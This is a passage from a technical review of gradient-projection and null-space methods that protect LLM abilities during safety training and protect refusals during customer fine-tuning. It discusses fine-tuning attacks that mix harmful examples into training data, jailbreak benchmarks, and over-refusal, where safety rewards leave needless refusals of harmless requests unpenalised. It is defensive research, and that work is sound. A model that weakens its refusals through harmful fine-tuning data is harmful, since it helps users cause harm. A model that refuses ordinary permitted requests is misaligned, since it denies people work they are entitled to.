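| Qwen, before | 55.8 | 56.9 | 16.00 | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 |
| Qwen, no protection | 88.4 | 51.8 | 65.80 | 95.53 | 0.53 | 51.94 |
| Qwen, OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 63.60 | 97.14 | 3.03 | 63.96 |
| Qwen, replay | 73.7 | 54.1 | 35.20 | 73.16 | 3.49 | 56.93 |
| Qwen, merging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 50.00 | 73.44 | 1.62 | 60.44 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 69.85 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 29.39 |
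| Llama, before | 62.7 | 49.3 | 15.80 | 56.59 | 1.90 | 67.28 |
| Llama, no protection | 79.7 | 43.1 | 59.40 | 99.87 | 0.28 | 43.25 |
| Llama, OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 45.80 | 94.48 | 3.28 | 57.67 |
| Llama, replay | 69.2 | 48.0 | 17.60 | 75.73 | 4.05 | 59.15 |
| Llama, merging | 72.7 | 48.2 | 36.00 | 83.29 | 1.04 | 62.11 |
| Llama, LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 | 80.80 | 99.93 | 0.07 | 16.82 |

The clearest benefit is in instruction following. On Qwen, OGPSA prevented nearly all of the 12-point fall in IFEval, and on Llama it prevented 60% of a 24-point fall. AdvGLUE scores were also higher with projection, at 72.35 instead of 66.92 on Qwen and 43.73 instead of 34.51 on Llama. MMLU scores moved by a point or so in either direction, and on Qwen the score was lower with projection (70.64) than without (72.14).

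Llama lost some safety in exchange. Projection lowered its WildChat score from 59.4 to 45.8 and its StrongReject score from 99.87 to 94.48. Both scores were also lower with projection after SFT alone and after DPO alone, and the largest fall in StrongReject, from 97.66 to 85.89, came with DPO alone. These losses don't show in the safety average because projection also kept Llama refusing stereotype prompts. Its refusals fell from 89.85 to 72.61 with unprotected training, but only to 88.12 with OGPSA.

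Replay and merging kept slightly more general ability than OGPSA on Llama, but their safety averages were 7 to 11 points lower. On Qwen they scored lower on both measures. LoRA made the models very safe but badly damaged their other abilities, perhaps partly because its learning rate was 100 times that of the other runs. Sun and colleagues report only one setting for each of these methods, so a different merging weight or a smaller share of general data might do better.

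None of the four safety tests penalizes a model for refusing too much, so a model that refused every request would get full marks for safety. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe questions. The general tests would expose a model that refused everything, and the LoRA scores on Qwen look rather like that, but a milder tendency to refuse could go unnoticed.

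Sun and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Size and training | IFEval before | IFEval, no protection | IFEval, OGPSA | StrongReject, no protection | StrongReject, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SFT | 22.55 | 17.19 | 23.84 | 86.53 | 85.38 |
| 0.5B, DPO | 22.55 | 16.08 | 22.37 | 74.75 | 79.97 |
| 3B, SFT | 54.71 | 51.39 | 53.97 | 69.20 | 66.93 |
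| 3B, DPO | 54.71 | 52.49 | 52.87 | 59.78 | 64.35 |
| 7B, SFT | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 | 90.48 | 87.43 |
| 7B, DPO | 64.33 | 63.22 | 63.40 | 63.60 | 72.64 |

IFEval was higher with projection in all six comparisons, though by less than half a point in two of them. With SFT, projection lowered StrongReject scores by 1 to 3 points at every size, as expected of a method that gives up some progress on safety. With DPO, it raised them by about 5 to 9 points, which the theory doesn't predict. AdamW may explain why scores didn't fall with DPO, since it largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so a shorter projected gradient need not mean a shorter step. But it doesn't explain why they rose. The fall on Llama also shows that DPO with projection isn't always safer.

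### The average gain

The abstract sums up the results after SFT and then DPO in one number, the average gain. With projection it rises from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. The number is the mean relative change over the ten tests:

average gain = (1/10) Σ (score after − score before) / score before

Applying this formula to the individual scores reproduces all four figures. The figures are misleading because dividing by the starting score gives enormous weight to tests on which the model initially scored near zero.

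The rise in average gain comes mainly from SimpleQA. On Qwen, projection raised the final SimpleQA score from 0.53 to 3.03. That is a difference of 2.5 percentage points, but it equals 75% of the starting score of 3.33, so it adds 7.5 points to the average gain over ten tests, out of a total rise of 8.8. On Llama, the change from 0.28 to 3.28 adds 15.8 points, more than the whole rise of 13.2, because the other nine tests together lowered the average gain.

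WildChat also distorts the number, because both models started at about 16 on WildChat. For Qwen, it accounts for 31 of the 34 points of average gain without projection and 30 of the 43 points with projection.

| Average gain | Qwen, no protection | Qwen, OGPSA | Llama, no protection | Llama, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests | 34.0% | 42.7% | 19.7% | 33.0% |
| Without SimpleQA | 47.1% | 48.5% | 31.4% | 28.6% |
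| Without SimpleQA and WildChat | 14.1% | 17.4% | 0.8% | 8.4% |

Leaving out SimpleQA nearly erases the advantage on Qwen and reverses it on Llama. Leaving out WildChat as well restores the advantage on both models, but it also removes the test on which projection reduced Llama's safety the most. Because removing a single test can change the result, this measure can't support a main conclusion.

The SimpleQA improvement is probably real, since the test has 4,326 questions and Qwen went from about 23 correct answers to about 131. But it may not reflect recovered knowledge. A model that has just trained on thousands of refusals may decline factual questions it could have answered, and scores on the multiple-choice MMLU test barely changed.

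The plain averages are better evidence for OGPSA than the average gain is. OGPSA reduced the loss of general ability from 5.1 points to 1.9 on Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 on Llama, while the safety averages changed by less than a point. IFEval and AdvGLUE account for 90% of that improvement on Qwen and 81% on Llama. There is therefore much stronger evidence that OGPSA protects instruction following and robustness to misleading text than that it protects general ability as a whole. For instance, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, Qwen scored 90.83 with projection and 89.61 without it after SFT.

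Small differences in these tables are not very reliable. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, and their HHH score for Qwen after SFT with OGPSA is 89.97 in the main results but 87.07 in the comparison of model sizes. The twelve-point difference in IFEval is much harder to attribute to noise.

### Projecting only under conflict

SAVeR², the conflict-only method from Sun and colleagues at Zhejiang University, also trains on the reasoning examples that supply its reference gradient. Each step therefore follows the sum of the projected safety gradient and the reasoning gradient. The reference gradient is never out of date, but the extra training makes it harder to tell how much the projection contributes.

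The Zhejiang group tested this on their 7-billion-parameter model by removing the projection and the selection of low-conflict examples from the full method. Scores fell from 93.06 to 90.60 on 500 mathematics problems, from 33.73 to 32.53 on the coding test LiveCodeBench, and from 78.01 to 68.66 on a safety test of whether the model recognizes danger in its written reasoning. When the group removed the reasoning examples instead, the coding score fell further, to 30.13, so ordinary training on reasoning examples seems to protect coding at least as well as the projection does.

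The group says that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but its coding results contradict this. The original model scored 39.76 on LiveCodeBench, six points more than the model trained with the full method. The group also applied SAVeR² to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which is almost 100 times the size of Qwen2.5-7B, and its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. That loss is small, but the comparison includes no run without projection, so we can't tell whether projection kept it small.

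## Can safety training be confined to changes that leave layer outputs on general tasks unchanged?

OGPSA blocks updates along two directions in the whole model, while Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), which Niu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, blocks far more. NSPO protects each layer's outputs on ordinary text about common sense, mathematics and code. It computes the protected directions once, before training.

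### How NSPO changes GRPO

Niu and colleagues draw 1,000 examples at random from a mixture of the three kinds of text and run them through the original model. For each layer they then take three steps:

1. Collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K, with one column per token.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of KKᵀ, which has the same null space as K but is much smaller.
3. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix Û, and form the projector Π = ÛÛᵀ.

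NSPO trains the model with GRPO on about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, using Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier, as the grader. For each layer, NSPO replaces the gradient G with GΠ, where Π is the projector.

NSPO also drops the KL penalty. The penalty applies to the training prompts, which here are safety prompts, so it resists change where the developer wants the model to change and does not directly protect mathematics or coding skills. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the model back towards unsafe behaviour and that projection is a better way to prevent excessive drift.

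### A layer with two inputs

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), and general tasks produce only the input (1, 2). Then KKᵀ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and its eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (2, −1)/√5, so Π has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2).

Let the safety gradient G have rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). The projected gradient GΠ has rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the layer's outputs change as follows.

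| | Output on the protected input (1, 2) | Output on a new input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
| After an ordinary step | (2.5, 1) | (2, 3.5) |
| After a projected step | (3, 2) | (2.4, 4.3) |

The projected step leaves the protected output unchanged and still changes the other one. But it raises the second output on the new input, whereas the ordinary step lowers it. Projection guarantees progress on the safety loss as a whole, but its effect on any particular input can be quite different from that of the original gradient.

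### What the theorems guarantee

NSPO preserves a layer's outputs as AlphaEdit does, by allowing only changes Δ with ΔK = 0. The protection carries over from one layer to the next. If the first layer's outputs on a sampled text stay the same, the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on up to the model's final output. This requires a separate projection for every weight matrix that changes, and the other weights, such as biases and the scaling factors in normalization layers, must stay fixed.

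Under these conditions, the protection is exact and lasts for the whole training run, because a sum of allowed changes is also allowed. But like AlphaEdit's guarantee, it covers only inputs in the span of the sampled inputs.

Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step cannot raise the safety loss, for the same reason as in the two-weight example. The theorem does not show how far the loss will fall. In the two-input layer, the projected step lowers it by 2.5 to first order, half as much as the ordinary step. As written, the theorem states that GRPO's objective does not rise, although GRPO is supposed to raise it. This looks like a sign error, and the proof still works once the sign is corrected.

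A second result is that projection never makes a gradient larger. Niu and colleagues call this a guarantee of stability, but that claim is too strong because training can be unstable even when projection doesn't enlarge the gradient.

Real layers don't meet the conditions for exact protection. A layer of Llama-3-8B typically has 4,096 inputs, and 1,000 examples could easily contain 100,000 tokens, so K probably spans every dimension and leaves no exact null space. Like Adam-NSCL, NSPO therefore uses a threshold, treating the general inputs as zero in directions where they are very small.

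This still gives a bound. Let u be an eigenvector of KKᵀ with eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalue is the sum, over all sampled tokens, of the squared component of the input along u. An allowed change acts only along the kept eigenvectors, so

‖ΔK‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖² ≤ 0.0005 ‖Δ‖²

where the double bars now stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The layer's outputs on the sampled inputs can therefore move only a little, relative to the size of the weight change. However, small shifts in early layers alter the inputs to later ones, and the bound for a later layer assumes its original inputs. Niu and colleagues don't report how many directions fall below the threshold, so it is hard to judge how much room the safety training had.

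The NSPO paper's plots suggest that the protection is only approximate. They compare the model's internal states on general prompts before and after training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO shifted these states about as much as standard GRPO did, though less than GRPO without the KL penalty. Exact protection would have left the states for the sampled texts unchanged. The plots were made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances, so they can't show how large the shifts were.

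The optimizer may weaken the protection further. Niu and colleagues project the gradient before the optimizer turns it into a step, and they do not name the optimizer. If they used Adam, the usual choice for language models, its rescaling would restore some of the change that the projection removed. In the two-input layer, Adam's first step would change every weight by about 0.1 and move the protected output from (3, 2) to (3.1, 1.9).

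### The main results

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them on seven safety benchmarks and seven general ones. The safety scores are attack success rates, so lower is better. GPT-4 judged the answers on six of the safety benchmarks, and a specialized classifier judged those on SORRY-Bench.

| Test | Llama, before | Llama, NSPO | Qwen, before | Qwen, NSPO |
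|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate (%)** | | | | |
| AdvBench | 1.36 | 0.06 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29 | 2.23 | 2.95 | 0.52 |
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.89 | 0.12 | 3.26 | 0.11 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 0.81 |
| **General ability (%)** | | | | |
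| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Every attack success rate fell, with most of the improvement on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because both models were already fairly safe on most of the benchmarks. Qwen lost essentially nothing on the general tests. Llama's largest loss was 2.92 points on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the maximum of 2.67 that Niu and colleagues give in their text.

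AlpacaEval is the only test of instruction following here, and it is an easy one because it scores how often the model wins comparisons against Alpaca-7B, a weak early model. Both models started above 94%. Niu and colleagues did not run IFEval, the test on which OGPSA showed its clearest benefit. NSPO may well protect instruction following, but these results can't show that it prevents the kind of damage that OGPSA reduced.

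Some of the general tests are also close to the text used to build K. The math examples in that text come from GSM8K, and the common-sense examples come from the project behind AlpacaEval. The stable scores on MMLU and MATH are more informative because they show that the protection extends somewhat beyond that text.

Small differences in the results warrant caution, even though Niu and colleagues averaged three runs. The untrained Qwen model's attack success rate on ALERT is 8.62% in the main results but 3.52% in the appendix. A different random selection of prompts might explain the gap.

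### Does the projection explain the results?

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with eight other training runs for each model. The table gives the three most informative of those runs, with unweighted averages over the seven tests of each kind. DPO-S is DPO with safety labels, W-DOOR trains on refusals while unlearning harmful answers, and BFPO trains on preferences for both safety and helpfulness.

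| Training | Llama, attack success | Llama, general | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| DPO-S | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |
| W-DOOR | 6.3 | 40.8 | 3.8 | 42.5 |
| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |

NSPO has the best balance of safety and general ability on both models, although BFPO kept slightly more general ability on Llama. However, NSPO differs from the methods it is compared with in much more than projection. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while NSPO has the model write new ones and grades them with Llama Guard. The new answers or a better reward could account for NSPO's advantage over DPO. On Qwen, DPO-S didn't improve safety at all, so that comparison mostly shows that this DPO run failed.

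The comparison with GRPO is better evidence because the reward and the training method stay the same. Niu and colleagues ran GRPO with the KL penalty, GRPO without it, and NSPO, and compared the models on five safety and five general tests. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but substantially damaged their general abilities, while adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety. NSPO made the models safe and preserved their general abilities. Since NSPO is GRPO without the penalty but with projection added, this is fairly good evidence that the projection protects general abilities.

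This result is weaker evidence that projection beats a KL penalty. The strength of the penalty is adjustable, and a fair test would try several values to find the best balance. Niu and colleagues appear to have tried only one, and it isn't clear which, because their text gives a weight of 0.1 while their list of settings gives 0.001. If they used 0.1, the penalty was 100 times stronger than the listed setting, which could easily be why standard GRPO learned so little safety.

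The runs may also have differed in length. The same list of settings gives one full pass over the data for GRPO and 0.4 of a pass for NSPO. If the comparison used these settings, GRPO without the penalty trained two and a half times as long, so it had more time to damage general skills. Longer training barely changed NSPO's MATH score, which was 74.9 with 40% of the data and 74.5 with all of it. But without a GRPO run on 40% of the data, we can't tell how much of the difference between the methods comes from the extra training. The lack of such a run also undermines the claim that NSPO is unusually data-efficient, since plain GRPO might also have learned most of what it could from 40% of the data.

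### Needless refusals

None of the 14 tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The appendix to the NSPO paper includes instructions for grading answers to OR-Bench, which does measure this, but no results from it. This omission matters because the reward comes from a safety classifier. A refusal is a safe answer to almost any prompt, so the reward does not discourage excessive refusals.

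Ordinary safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests more often. In *SafeEvo* (2026), supervised safety training with LoRA raised Llama-3-8B's rate of needless refusals on XSTest from 0.8% to 18.8%. A more selective method from the same paper raised it only to 1.6%, so most of the increase was avoidable.

As with OGPSA, stable general scores don't rule out mild over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to kill a computer process. This question shares words with harmful requests, and its layer inputs may lie partly outside the space spanned by those from math problems, code and everyday instructions. If so, the null-space constraint doesn't guarantee that the layer outputs for the question stay the same, while the safety reward pushes the model to refuse anything similar to a harmful request. Adding harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts to the sample would be an obvious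 remedy, though it might also block some of the changes needed to refuse harmful ones.

### Building the constraint into LoRA

*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (Fang, Tzou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same constraint to protect reasoning learned through reinforcement learning while the model learns new tasks through SFT. Its method, NB-LoRA, restricts the update itself, so it does not need to project the gradient.

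In place of LoRA's usual product of two thin matrices, NB-LoRA learns

Δ = BCNᵀ

where B and C are trainable and the columns of N are a fixed orthonormal basis of the approximate null space. In the two-input layer, N is the single column (2, −1)/√5. Every row of Δ is then a multiple of (2, −1), so Δ gives zero on the protected input (1, 2) whatever the values of B and C. Adam can rescale their gradients without breaking the constraint, which removes the weakness that NSPO may have.

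The null space is approximate. Fang and colleagues have the model write solutions to 512 math problems and collect the layer inputs for every token. They block the main directions that account for 99% of the inputs' total squared length and leave the rest open. In six layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the open directions averaged 34% of the input dimensions for the attention matrices, and 29% and 45% for the two feed-forward matrices. The share for the attention matrices ranged from 67% in the first layer to 19% in a late layer.

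They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on MATH problems and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. Each model then learned nine new tasks separately: eight multiple-choice or true-or-false tests of common sense and one test of calling software tools. The table gives average accuracy on the new tasks and average accuracy afterwards on the kind of math problem each model first trained on.

| Method | 3B, new tasks | 3B, math | 1.5B, new tasks | 1.5B, math |
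|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | – | 63.8 | – | 80.1 |
| LoRA | 84.7 | 13.9 | 79.8 | 16.7 |
| LoRA-Null | 83.6 | 55.0 | 74.2 | 60.0 |
| Replay | 84.5 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Self-distillation | 69.8 | 63.2 | 11.9 | 79.9 |
| Projection at every step | 83.9 | 63.3 | 72.1 | 78.8 |
| NB-LoRA | 84.6 | 63.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

NB-LoRA kept nearly all of the math ability and learned the new tasks almost as well as ordinary LoRA. LoRA-Null, which starts the adapter in the null space but lets it move anywhere afterwards, lost much more of the math ability. So the constraint has to hold throughout training, not just at the start.

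Adam-NSCL, a method from Wang and colleagues, projects the update at every step and was applied here to all the model's weights. It protected mathematics about as well as NB-LoRA, so the benefit comes from the null-space constraint rather than from NB-LoRA's way of imposing it. On the smaller model, Adam-NSCL averaged lower on new tasks, mainly because it scored 6.5% on tool use against NB-LoRA's 62.9%. That test has only 62 questions, and two other methods scored zero on it. NB-LoRA has a clearer advantage in speed and memory. On the 3B model it ran 6.3 times faster and used less than half the peak memory, though some of this saving comes from LoRA itself.

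Much of the damage from ordinary LoRA was probably a change in answering style rather than a loss of knowledge. After training on short multiple-choice answers, the model answered math problems with only "the correct answer is" and a wrong number. After training on tool use, which requires longer answers, the 3B model still scored 58.2% in mathematics. NB-LoRA prevented the short-answer style from spreading to math problems. That is useful, but probably easier than protecting knowledge that the new task would overwrite.

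The protection also extended to math tests whose problems were not used to compute the null space. Fang and colleagues built the 3B model's constraint from MATH problems alone. Its GSM8K score went from 84.2 to 84.3 after SFT, while ordinary LoRA reduced the score to zero. Its score on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU fell from 65.9 to 63.6. All these tests involve mathematics or science, so they don't show whether the constraint preserves unrelated skills.

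The cutoff could be lowered from 99% to 80% of the total squared length without reducing the average math score much. On the 3B model, the average was still 62.3 when 80% was blocked, but 48.1 at 75%. Some individual tasks did more damage at higher cutoffs. At 90%, learning HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a story, reduced the math score to 53.7. Learning the new tasks also required changes to the feed-forward blocks. When Fang and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, average accuracy on the eight common-sense tasks was 66.3%, compared with 85.4% for the full method.

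The model could still learn a new skill after a first round of training. Fang and colleagues trained the 3B model on all eight common-sense tasks together, recomputed the null space to protect those tasks and mathematics, and then trained it on tool use. Its tool-use score rose from 35.5% to 74.2%, while its scores stayed at about 84.6% on common sense and about 63.8% on math. Afterwards, between 23% and 33% of the input dimensions were still open to updates on average, depending on the type of matrix.

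NB-LoRA is stronger evidence than NSPO that a null-space constraint can prevent severe damage, because Fang and colleagues report a loss of about 50 points without the constraint and almost none with it. But they tested smaller models and did not measure safety. Refusing harmful requests may require changes along directions that the model uses heavily for general text, so learning to answer multiple-choice questions under the constraint doesn't show that a model can also learn to refuse under it. The best evidence on that question is still NSPO's comparison with GRPO.

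## How can fine-tuning on a new task be kept from undoing safety?

OGPSA and NSPO protect a model's skills while it learns to be safer. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model have the reverse problem: the model must learn the customer's task and still refuse harmful requests. The customer supplies the examples, and the company trains and hosts the model. Harmless examples can weaken refusals, and some customers will include harmful ones, by accident or on purpose. Most defences assume that the company has a small trusted set of harmful prompts, usually with safe answers, that it can use to identify dangerous changes to the model.

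### Projecting the customer's gradient under conflict

At every step, SafeGrad computes a gradient u on the customer's data and a gradient s on the trusted safety data. It then applies A-GEM's rule, which removes the component of u along s only if the two gradients conflict. SafeGrad updates the model using u′ + ρs, where u′ is u after this rule is applied and ρ is a weight that Yi and colleagues normally set to 1. Unlike PCGrad, which corrects both gradients, SafeGrad corrects only u.

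Because it adds ρs, SafeGrad trains the model for safety as well as protecting the safety it already has. The safety loss is a KL penalty against the original model, measured on the safety data. This loss covers every possible next token, so it provides much more information about how the original behaved than ordinary SFT on refusals, which rewards only the words of the sample answer.

In the earlier two-weight example, the customer's gradient is (3, 1) and the safety gradient is (−2, 1). A step against their plain sum lowers only the customer's loss. SafeGrad first projects the customer's gradient to (1, 2), then adds the safety gradient to get (−1, 3). At a learning rate of 0.1, a step against this combined gradient lowers the safety loss by 0.5 and leaves the customer's loss unchanged. Because SafeGrad doesn't project the safety gradient, a strong conflict can cancel all progress on the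 customer's task. Real conflicts appear to be much weaker than this one.

In their main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Harmful prompts with harmful answers made up 5% to 25% of the data. The defence had 100 safety examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flags as unsafe. SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the customer's data, and PTST adds a safety instruction to the prompt only after training.

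| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% | Average of five shares | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.90 | 53.00 | 53.80 | 49.36 | 94.29 |
| SafeInstr | 3.10 | 24.20 | 37.50 | 22.84 | 94.22 |
| PTST | 3.70 | 13.60 | 19.70 | 11.70 | 93.39 |
| SafeGrad | 3.30 | 4.30 | 4.20 | 4.02 | 93.71 |

SafeGrad's score barely rose as the share of harmful data grew, while SafeInstr's rose twelvefold. This also held for other tasks and models. SafeGrad averaged 3.80 after fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems. After fine-tuning on the film reviews, it averaged 2.92 with Llama-3-8B and 5.78 with Qwen2.5-7B.

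### How much of this comes from the projection?

Even when all the data was harmful, the cosine between the two gradients was only −0.16. In the table's experiments, at most a quarter of the data was harmful, and at that level the cosine was −0.05. By the squared-cosine rule, projection then removes 0.25% of the squared length of the customer's gradient.

Removing so little can still matter if the customer's gradient is much longer than the safety gradient. With ρ = 1 and no projection, the first-order change in the safety loss is

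−η(⟨u, s⟩ + ‖s‖²) = −η‖s‖² (1 + r cos φ)

where r is the length of u divided by the length of s. Projection sets the term r cos φ to zero when it is negative. If the gradients are equally long and the cosine is −0.05, that term cancels only 5% of the safety progress, and the projection hardly matters. If the customer's gradient is 20 times as long, the term cancels all of it.

Such a large ratio is plausible early in training. The KL loss and its gradient are zero at the start, when the model is identical to the original, and probably stay small while the two models remain similar. But Yi and colleagues don't report the lengths, so we can't tell from the cosines alone how much the projection contributes. They also pass the combined gradient to AdamW, which can restore part of what the projection removed.

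Yi and colleagues report no run that keeps the KL loss but drops the projection, which would be the obvious way to isolate the projection's effect. Their closest comparison is at 20% harmful data, where SafeInstr scored 32.7, SafeGrad with an ordinary SFT safety loss scored 11.7, and SafeGrad with the KL loss scored 4.4. The improvement from 11.7 to 4.4 comes from the change of loss.

The larger improvement, from 32.7 to 11.7, comes from combining the projection with much more safety training. SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples with 1,000 others, so a batch of ten contains about one safety example. SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it the same weight as the customer's gradient.

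Raising the KL loss weight ρ from 0.5 to as much as 100 made little difference, lowering the harmful score from 4.4 to 3.4 at best. This could be because projection had already removed the conflict, or because a modest KL loss is enough by itself. The results are therefore good evidence that SafeGrad works as a whole, but weak evidence that projection is the reason.

### A low-rank safety subspace

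SafeGrad represents safety by one average gradient, which can hide harm to particular kinds of refusal, just as A-GEM's average could hide harm to one old task. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents safety by a subspace instead. Its method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with that subspace.

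They base SPF on three findings about models that have already had safety training:

- Safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, meaning that a few directions account for most of them, while task gradients spread over many more.
- The two subspaces are often negatively correlated, so fine-tuning tends to push against safety.
- A single safety example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

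If safety gradients occupy few directions, a method can protect them with little computation and leave nearly all the others free for learning the new task. Zhang and colleagues prove that training with SPF still converges on the task and that safety drift is bounded. In their experiments, SPF maintained task performance and recovered nearly all of the original safety, even when the fine-tuning data was adversarial. It also withstood long fine-tuning and jailbreak attacks that adapt to the model.

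The second finding concerns the part of the gradient inside the safety subspace, while SafeGrad's cosine of 0.02 on harmless data compares complete gradients, so the two need not conflict. If the part of a task gradient inside the safety subspace makes up 3% of its length and points directly against the safety gradient, the cosine between the complete gradients is only −0.03, even though the conflict inside the subspace is as strong as it can be. A task gradient can therefore push consistently against safety while the cosine stays near zero, though a positive cosine, like SafeGrad's 0.02, means that this particular step helps safety on average.

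The low rank of refusal gradients also needs careful interpretation. A layer's gradient is a sum of terms δxᵀ, one for each token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Refusals are often short and tend to begin with the same few words, which would make their gradients low-rank regardless of the model's structure. Comparing them with task gradients is informative only if both come from similar amounts of text. The gradient from one example may well capture the dominant direction but miss weaker ones that matter for unusual requests.

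### Repairing the weights after the step

In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure the safety loss instead of checking for conflict. They take the task step, and if the loss on a batch of safety data then exceeds a threshold τ, they move the weights back towards safety.

Let ℓ be the safety loss after the task step, g its gradient there, and d the correction. The aim is to find the smallest correction that brings the loss down to the threshold, treating the loss as a straight line:

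minimize ‖d‖² subject to ℓ + ⟨g, d⟩ ≤ τ

If ℓ is already at or below τ, no correction is necessary. Otherwise ⟨g, d⟩ has to be at most −(ℓ − τ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨g, d⟩ is never below −‖g‖‖d‖, so d must have a length of at least (ℓ − τ)/‖g‖. The shortest correction has exactly that length and points directly against g:

d = −((ℓ − τ) / ‖g‖²) g

For example, let g = (−2, 1), ℓ = 0.7 and τ = 0.2. The fraction is 0.5/5 = 0.1, so the correction is (0.2, −0.1). It lowers the linear estimate of the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, to the threshold of 0.2.

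This is closely related to SafeGrad's projection. Suppose that the safety loss was exactly τ before a conflicting task step −ηu, and that g hardly changed during the step. Then ℓ − τ is about −η⟨g, u⟩, and the task step and correction together equal

−η(u − (⟨u, g⟩ / ‖g‖²) g)

which is a step against SafeGrad's projected gradient. Away from the threshold the two methods behave differently. SPARD lets a conflicting step pass if the model is still safe enough. If the model has become unsafe, SPARD corrects the accumulated damage even when the latest step shows no conflict. That makes it better suited to the kind of collapse that Guo and colleagues produced with examples whose gradients did not resemble those of harmful data.

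In practice, Chen and colleagues limit the correction by keeping the number multiplying g no higher than the task's learning rate, 0.00005. If the safety loss is 0.1 above the threshold, the full correction fits under this limit only when ‖g‖² is at least 2,000. Gradients in fine-tuning are typically much shorter, so the limit probably applies to most corrections. A limited correction is an ordinary training step on the safety loss, so SPARD probably amounts to alternating between task and safety steps, with a safety step only when the safety loss is too high.

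Removing the limit on the correction lowered the average attack success rate from 9.45% to 5.03%, but lowered math accuracy from 85.77% to 81.92%. The main results therefore use the limited correction, which doesn't guarantee that the loss returns to the threshold, even to first order.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on GSM8K with extra math problems, and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. They repeated this with four sources of harmful examples. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the models' answers to harmful prompts. Lisa, another defence in the comparison, alternates between training on task data and safety data, and penalizes large changes to the weights.

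| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, math (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.02 | 77.71 | 30.60 | 62.32 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.93 | 86.77 | 91.36 | 72.27 |
| SafeInstr | 73.59 | 86.28 | 82.01 | 72.21 |
| Lisa | 19.12 | 78.45 | 24.19 | 65.03 |
| SafeGrad | 30.18 | 85.71 | 71.77 | 64.29 |
| SPARD | 9.45 | 85.77 | 12.09 | 71.23 |

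SPARD kept most of the gain in mathematics and made both models safer than they were before fine-tuning. It must also have added safety behaviour, since protection alone could at best have kept attack success rates at their original level. Those rates don't measure whether the models also began to refuse more harmless requests.

SafeGrad did much worse here than in its original paper, although the percentages in the two papers aren't directly comparable because the judges and prompts differ. Within this test, it clearly failed on Llama, where the average attack success rate rose from 30.60% to 71.77%. With one source of harmful data, the rate was 98.37%, almost the same as the 99.80% for plain fine-tuning.

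The training settings may explain some of it. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as the SafeGrad paper's and LoRA matrices four times as wide. Larger steps make the first-order argument less accurate. Researchers may also tune a rival method less carefully than their own. At the very least, SafeGrad's protection seems to depend on the training setup.

### Which safety examples to use

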